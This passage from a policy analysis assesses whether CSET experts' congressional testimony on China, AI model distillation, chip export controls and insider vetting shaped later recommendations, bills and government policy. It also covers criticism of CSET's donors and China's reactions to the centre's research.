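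Toner and the agencies disagree less than it seems, because a company can make distillation central to its plans and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. A better test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models and compare the results. Until someone publishes such a test, Toner's cautious estimate is easier to support than the official's claim about the main cause.

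The agencies reported that Chinese companies spread their requests across cloud providers, resellers and proxy services known as "transfer stations", and switch routes automatically when one is blocked. This also supports her choice of remedy, because a single American company sees only part of such a campaign, and companies that share what they see are more likely to recognise it.

### China's mixed motives

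Andrew Lohn testified to the Commission eight days after Toner's Senate hearing. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) warned against assuming that China wants what American companies want. American developers are racing to build the most capable AI and put that goal ahead of almost everything else. He thinks Chinese developers are trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most work. Those models undercut American sales and weaken the influence the United States would have as the world's supplier.

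Beijing blocks American AI services, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate a week before the testimony that China had not yet bought any of the AI chips Washington had recently agreed to sell it. Lohn suggested that Chinese leaders fear relying on technology that a foreign government could cut off or that its makers could have tampered with. Yet Chinese companies smuggle chips and distil American models, and the government recruits foreign-trained experts.

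Lohn thought the motive for outright theft was growing, because the best models had begun to give an advantage in cyberattacks. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so China could not buy access and test it. The company also held a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which would itself be worth stealing.

Lohn said it was unclear whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. Chinese officials have used a similar uncertainty in their defence. Reuters reported that when US officials complained in July 2026, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and offered to act only where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

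Ordinary cybersecurity is easier to regulate. Toner asked Congress to push companies to improve their security, but Lohn went further and wanted specific federal requirements. As a way to spare small firms, he pointed to a California law that covers only developers with very large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue. He thought that if Congress could not agree on a law, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might be able to issue binding rules, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways.

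Lohn's broadest proposal was that Congress should demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before giving them public support. The developers want energy and water for their data centres, financial backing, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. Without those assurances, Lohn argued, Americans would bear the burden of this support while China shared the benefits.

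The condition would give Congress a strong bargaining position, since companies need much of this help soon. But Lohn did not say which assurances would be adequate. A workable condition would have to treat theft of model weights and distillation differently, because a company can show that few employees have access to its weights but cannot promise to stop all distillation while it sells answers to millions of customers.

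### Keeping foreign researchers and vetting insiders

Toner observed that training methods often pass between companies, and between countries, when researchers change jobs. CSET's witnesses have nevertheless argued since the centre's first year that the United States should attract more foreign talent. Toner asked the Commission for immigration reform in June 2019, and Jason Matheny testified about skilled workers before the House Budget Committee in September 2020.

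Will Hunt applied the argument to computer chips. CSET estimated that new American chip plants would need about 3,500 foreign-born staff. Immigration therefore matters to the chip policy that other CSET witnesses had discussed, because subsidies for factories don't quickly produce engineers who know how to run them.

By 2026 the witnesses were also treating talent as a security issue. Lohn described how Beijing draws researchers to China through coercion and through rewards such as those in its Thousand Talents Program. He said American policies that repelled foreigners had helped this effort. He recommended granting visas to skilled workers, admitting foreign students, and making the United States more welcoming to those already there.

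Toner also supported foreign researchers, but she wanted AI companies to vet and monitor their staff intensively. She thought state employment laws might discourage this and asked Congress to consider removing such barriers. Ding's conviction shows why companies worry about insiders. It could also lead them to suspect every Chinese employee, which would drive away people on whom the American lead depends. Toner called for "a scalpel" to identify individual risks and rejected a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She did not specify what should disqualify someone, which is hard to decide because intentions are much harder to check than nationality.

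Limiting access avoids some of the conflict. Hundreds of OpenAI employees could have exploited the weaknesses that Saunders described, and a company can fix such weaknesses without treating foreign staff differently. Limiting access works best for model weights, which few people need to copy, and less well for a training method that can be described in one sentence, because the researchers who use the method have to know it. To protect such methods, a company depends on careful vetting and on its researchers wanting to stay, and crude vetting gives foreign researchers a reason to leave.

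## Whether the testimony changed law or policy

CSET's witnesses have recommended several steps that the government later took or that members of Congress later proposed. This is weak evidence of influence, because witnesses often recommend ideas already circulating in Washington and committees often invite people whose views suit the hearing. A good case for influence needs a request that came first, was specific enough to recognise later, and had few other advocates. A statement from the person who made the decision would be even stronger evidence.

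Influence could run through several routes, and each would leave its own kind of evidence.

| Route | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's annual report | A citation of the witness beside a recommendation | A recommendation on the same subject |
| A bill | Distinctive wording from the testimony, or credit from the sponsor | A similar aim |
| Pressure from a legislator | A letter or question that relies on the testimony | Praise at the hearing |
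| Staff who join the government | A record of what they drafted or decided | A job title |

Some influence would leave no public evidence. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Commissioner Michael Kuiken said the Commission talks regularly with the executive branch, including US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. An argument from a hearing could reach an official in those talks without anyone recording its source.

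### What became of Dohmen's requests

Dohmen (2025) asked for more money for BIS, planning exercises before new export controls, a research centre working from open sources, and investment at home. Nine months later the Commission sent Congress 28 recommendations.

Dohmen's request for BIS funding was the most likely to succeed, but the Commission had already asked Congress to pay for more BIS agents, analysts and data tools, according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a trade-law briefing on its 2024 report. Even a large rise in the BIS budget would therefore be weak evidence of Dohmen's influence.

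Dohmen's proposed planning exercises are a better test of the testimony's influence because they were more distinctive. She wanted Commerce to set out in advance each control's aims, assumptions, and cost to American and allied firms. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) deals with BIS in recommendations 1 and 10, and neither includes such an exercise. Recommendation 1 would merge BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and other bodies. Recommendation 10 would require tracking technology on advanced chips, reward people who report violations, and turn the presumption that BIS will refuse certain licences into a firm policy of refusal. These changes would strengthen enforcement, which Dohmen also wanted, but her exercises would also have tested whether a control was worth imposing.

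Recommendation 10, which would place an intelligence unit inside BIS, comes closest to the research centre Dohmen proposed. The unit would use analysts from the intelligence services to catch people evading the controls, while her centre would follow foreign science through public sources. The Commission largely agreed with her on domestic investment. It proposed grants, loans, training and research hubs for important industries, partly by renewing the CHIPS and Science Act. Congress had passed that law in 2022, so the agreement shows only that she and the Commission both favoured an existing policy.

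Dohmen was also one of 50 witnesses at the six hearings that informed the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), which drew on classified and unclassified briefings as well. The chapter on Chinese manufacturing and innovation, the subject of Dohmen's hearing, includes a recommendation on technology competition with China that outsiders cannot compare with her proposals because it is classified.

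The Commission seems to have reached a different view from Dohmen's on the military effect of the controls. She expected them to do little to slow China's armed forces. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that export controls are keeping the Chinese military behind in AI. The Commission is unlikely to have overlooked her argument, because Randall Schriver and Kuiken, who co-chaired her hearing, were chair and vice chair when it published the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). New evidence may have persuaded them, or they may never have accepted her argument.

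A Commission recommendation also does not guarantee a change in policy. Two months after the Commission called for a firm policy of refusal, BIS relaxed its licensing of H200 chips for China. The Commission had also proposed a new licence exception, with identity checks, to let Chinese customers rent advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them, but in November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on renting.

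A scandal and an instruction from the White House explain the timing of that rule better than any hearing does. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

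### What became of Toner's requests

In April 2026 Toner asked Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. Chuck Grassley, chair of the committee she was addressing, had introduced the bill in May 2025, so her endorsement cannot have prompted it.

Toner's earlier testimony is a more plausible influence, because in September 2024 she asked a Judiciary subcommittee for the same kind of protection. It may have strengthened the case for a bill, but Grassley was already pursuing the problem. He had written to OpenAI in August about agreements that might stop its employees from reporting concerns to the authorities. The employees who complained about those agreements are a more likely source of his interest.

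Toner also asked the Department of Justice to state that AI companies may work together against distillation and other misuse without breaking antitrust law. The companies already share some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but she had heard privately that their lawyers advise them to limit this cooperation. Guidance from the department could change that advice without a vote in Congress.

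Seven months later the question was still open. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. That is close to Toner's position, though by then the debate also covered cooperation on safety. Their support makes guidance more likely, but it doesn't show that they got the idea from her.

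Toner also wanted the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation, and whether their government was helping. Five months later, the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI partly answered these questions. The timing means her testimony could have prompted it, but the agencies had ample reason to investigate without her. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published evidence of distillation before she testified, and OpenAI had written to the House committee on competition with China.

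### Bills that resemble the testimony

The Chip Security Act, also introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. Dohmen's written requests, made three months earlier, did not include anything that specific. The Commission recommended tracking technology that November, six months after the bill was introduced, so it may have taken the idea from Congress.

The MATCH Act is closer to what CSET's witnesses wanted. It is meant to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones, and both Wolf and Dohmen had argued that controls work best when allies share them. American equipment makers also have an interest in this, because they lose sales when foreign competitors can still supply Chinese factories. Legislators could also have got the idea from them.

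Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. In 2024, Toner had asked for independent audits and clearer liability. The MONITOR Act would go further than she asked by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

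CSET has no documented role in any of these five bills, and the resemblances are too general to establish one. Toner wrote in 2026 that experts with widely varying politics agreed on disclosure rules as a minimum. If she was right, a legislator could have taken the idea from any of them.

### From Lohn's hearing to the Commission's report

Lohn's Commission hearing on 30 April 2026 was about China's collection of data. Commissioner Leland Miller, who co-chaired it, presented its findings to the Senate Special Committee on Aging seven weeks later. *On Chinese Data Dominance and the Weaponization of Data Against American Citizens* (Miller, 2026) described Chinese laws that compel companies to hand over data in secret, the penetration of American phone networks, and the open sale of Americans' location and health records. Miller argued that older people are especially exposed to fraud because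 they hold a large share of the country's wealth and have the longest medical histories.

Miller quoted witnesses without naming them, and he did not mention CSET. He also left out Lohn's main subject, the theft of AI technology, and Lohn's proposed condition on public support for AI developers. Miller discussed AI mainly as a tool for combining bulk data into profiles of individuals. He told the senators that the Commission would not have recommendations on the subject until November. Speaking for himself, he asked for a law to protect sensitive data and for tighter control of data brokers, the companies that buy and sell personal information.

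The Commission then made recommendations on both subjects. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that the Commission wants brokers to obtain consent before they sell or share personal information. It also wants a ban on transfers of sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even when the person consents. The hearing's central subject went from the witnesses to a Senate committee and into formal recommendations in less than seven months, but Congress still has to act on them.

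Lohn's own contribution is harder to find. In Radio Free Asia's account, the recommendation closest to his testimony is for independent security reviews and expiring approvals when Chinese open-weight models are used in areas such as critical infrastructure. Lohn had warned that free Chinese models undercut American sales, whereas the Commission's stated concern is the risk to data and networks. The account covers only some of the 30 recommendations, so others may reflect his testimony.

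### Jobs in government

Researchers who join the government can apply their ideas directly. Lohn served on the National Security Council staff as Director for Emerging Technology (CSET, 2026), which gave him access to policymakers. His title does not show which decisions he affected, and he testified to the Commission later.

The link to the 2022 chip rules is stronger. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan worked at CSET before joining President Biden's National Security Council staff, where Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held a White House post in the same field until mid-2022, a few months before the rules appeared. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), written at CSET, recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment.

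This is better evidence than a similar sentence in a bill, because people who had studied the policy at CSET later worked in the office that helped shape it. It doesn't show who proposed each rule, or whether the administration would have acted without the former CSET staff. BIS had its own specialists, and the United States had been tightening controls on Chinese technology companies since the first Trump administration. If CSET did influence the rules, its research and former staff probably mattered more than its testimony.

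### The criticism of CSET's donors

These moves also attracted criticism. Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies who were paid by an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, CSET's largest early donor. Critics linked the network to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into work on the risks of advanced AI. They feared the network would draw legislators' attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards hypothetical catastrophes. They also suspected strict rules would favour the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same donors.

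CSET's testimony only partly supports this criticism. Toner's warnings about AGI match the concerns of Open Philanthropy, her former employer. But the audits, disclosure and liability she asked for would impose costs on the leading companies. She and Dohmen also assessed the chip controls differently, which would be less likely if CSET took instructions from its main donor.

But a donor can have influence without giving instructions. By funding a large research centre, Open Philanthropy helped to decide which subjects would have well-prepared experts when Congress sought witnesses. Researchers working on less well-funded problems had fewer opportunities to testify. Open Philanthropy could have this influence even if every CSET witness said exactly what they believed.

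### Reactions from China

Some of the clearest reactions to CSET's work came from China. Bloomberg News reported in *China limits overseas access to data* (2023) that Chinese authorities were restricting foreign access to some public information after studies by think tanks such as CSET. Officials were worried about what the studies revealed about cooperation between the military and private companies. If such limits spread, CSET will have less access to the contract records and documents for translation that its testimony depends on. The limits also make it harder to run the open-source centre that Dohmen proposed.

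Anna Puglisi wrote a report at CSET about BGI, a large Chinese genomics group, and BGI responded with letters threatening to sue her personally for libel. Georgetown initially refused to cover her costs if BGI took her to court. In September 2024, after leaving CSET, she described the threats to the House committee on competition with China.

American law generally protects witnesses from defamation claims over what they tell a legislature, but it gives no such blanket protection to a report published on a website. A researcher whose testimony is protected can therefore still face ruinous legal costs over the study behind it. Without her employer's support, even a weak claim could make her withdraw her findings or avoid the subject in future.

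After the hearing, Jimmy Quinn reported Georgetown's answer in National Review. A university representative said Georgetown stood "fully behind the report" and was prepared to defend it and its authors if the letters led to formal legal action. The timing suggests that her public testimony helped bring about that commitment, though the university may already have been reconsidering. The commitment depended on BGI going to court, so it did not settle who would pay for a lawyer while the company was only sending letters.
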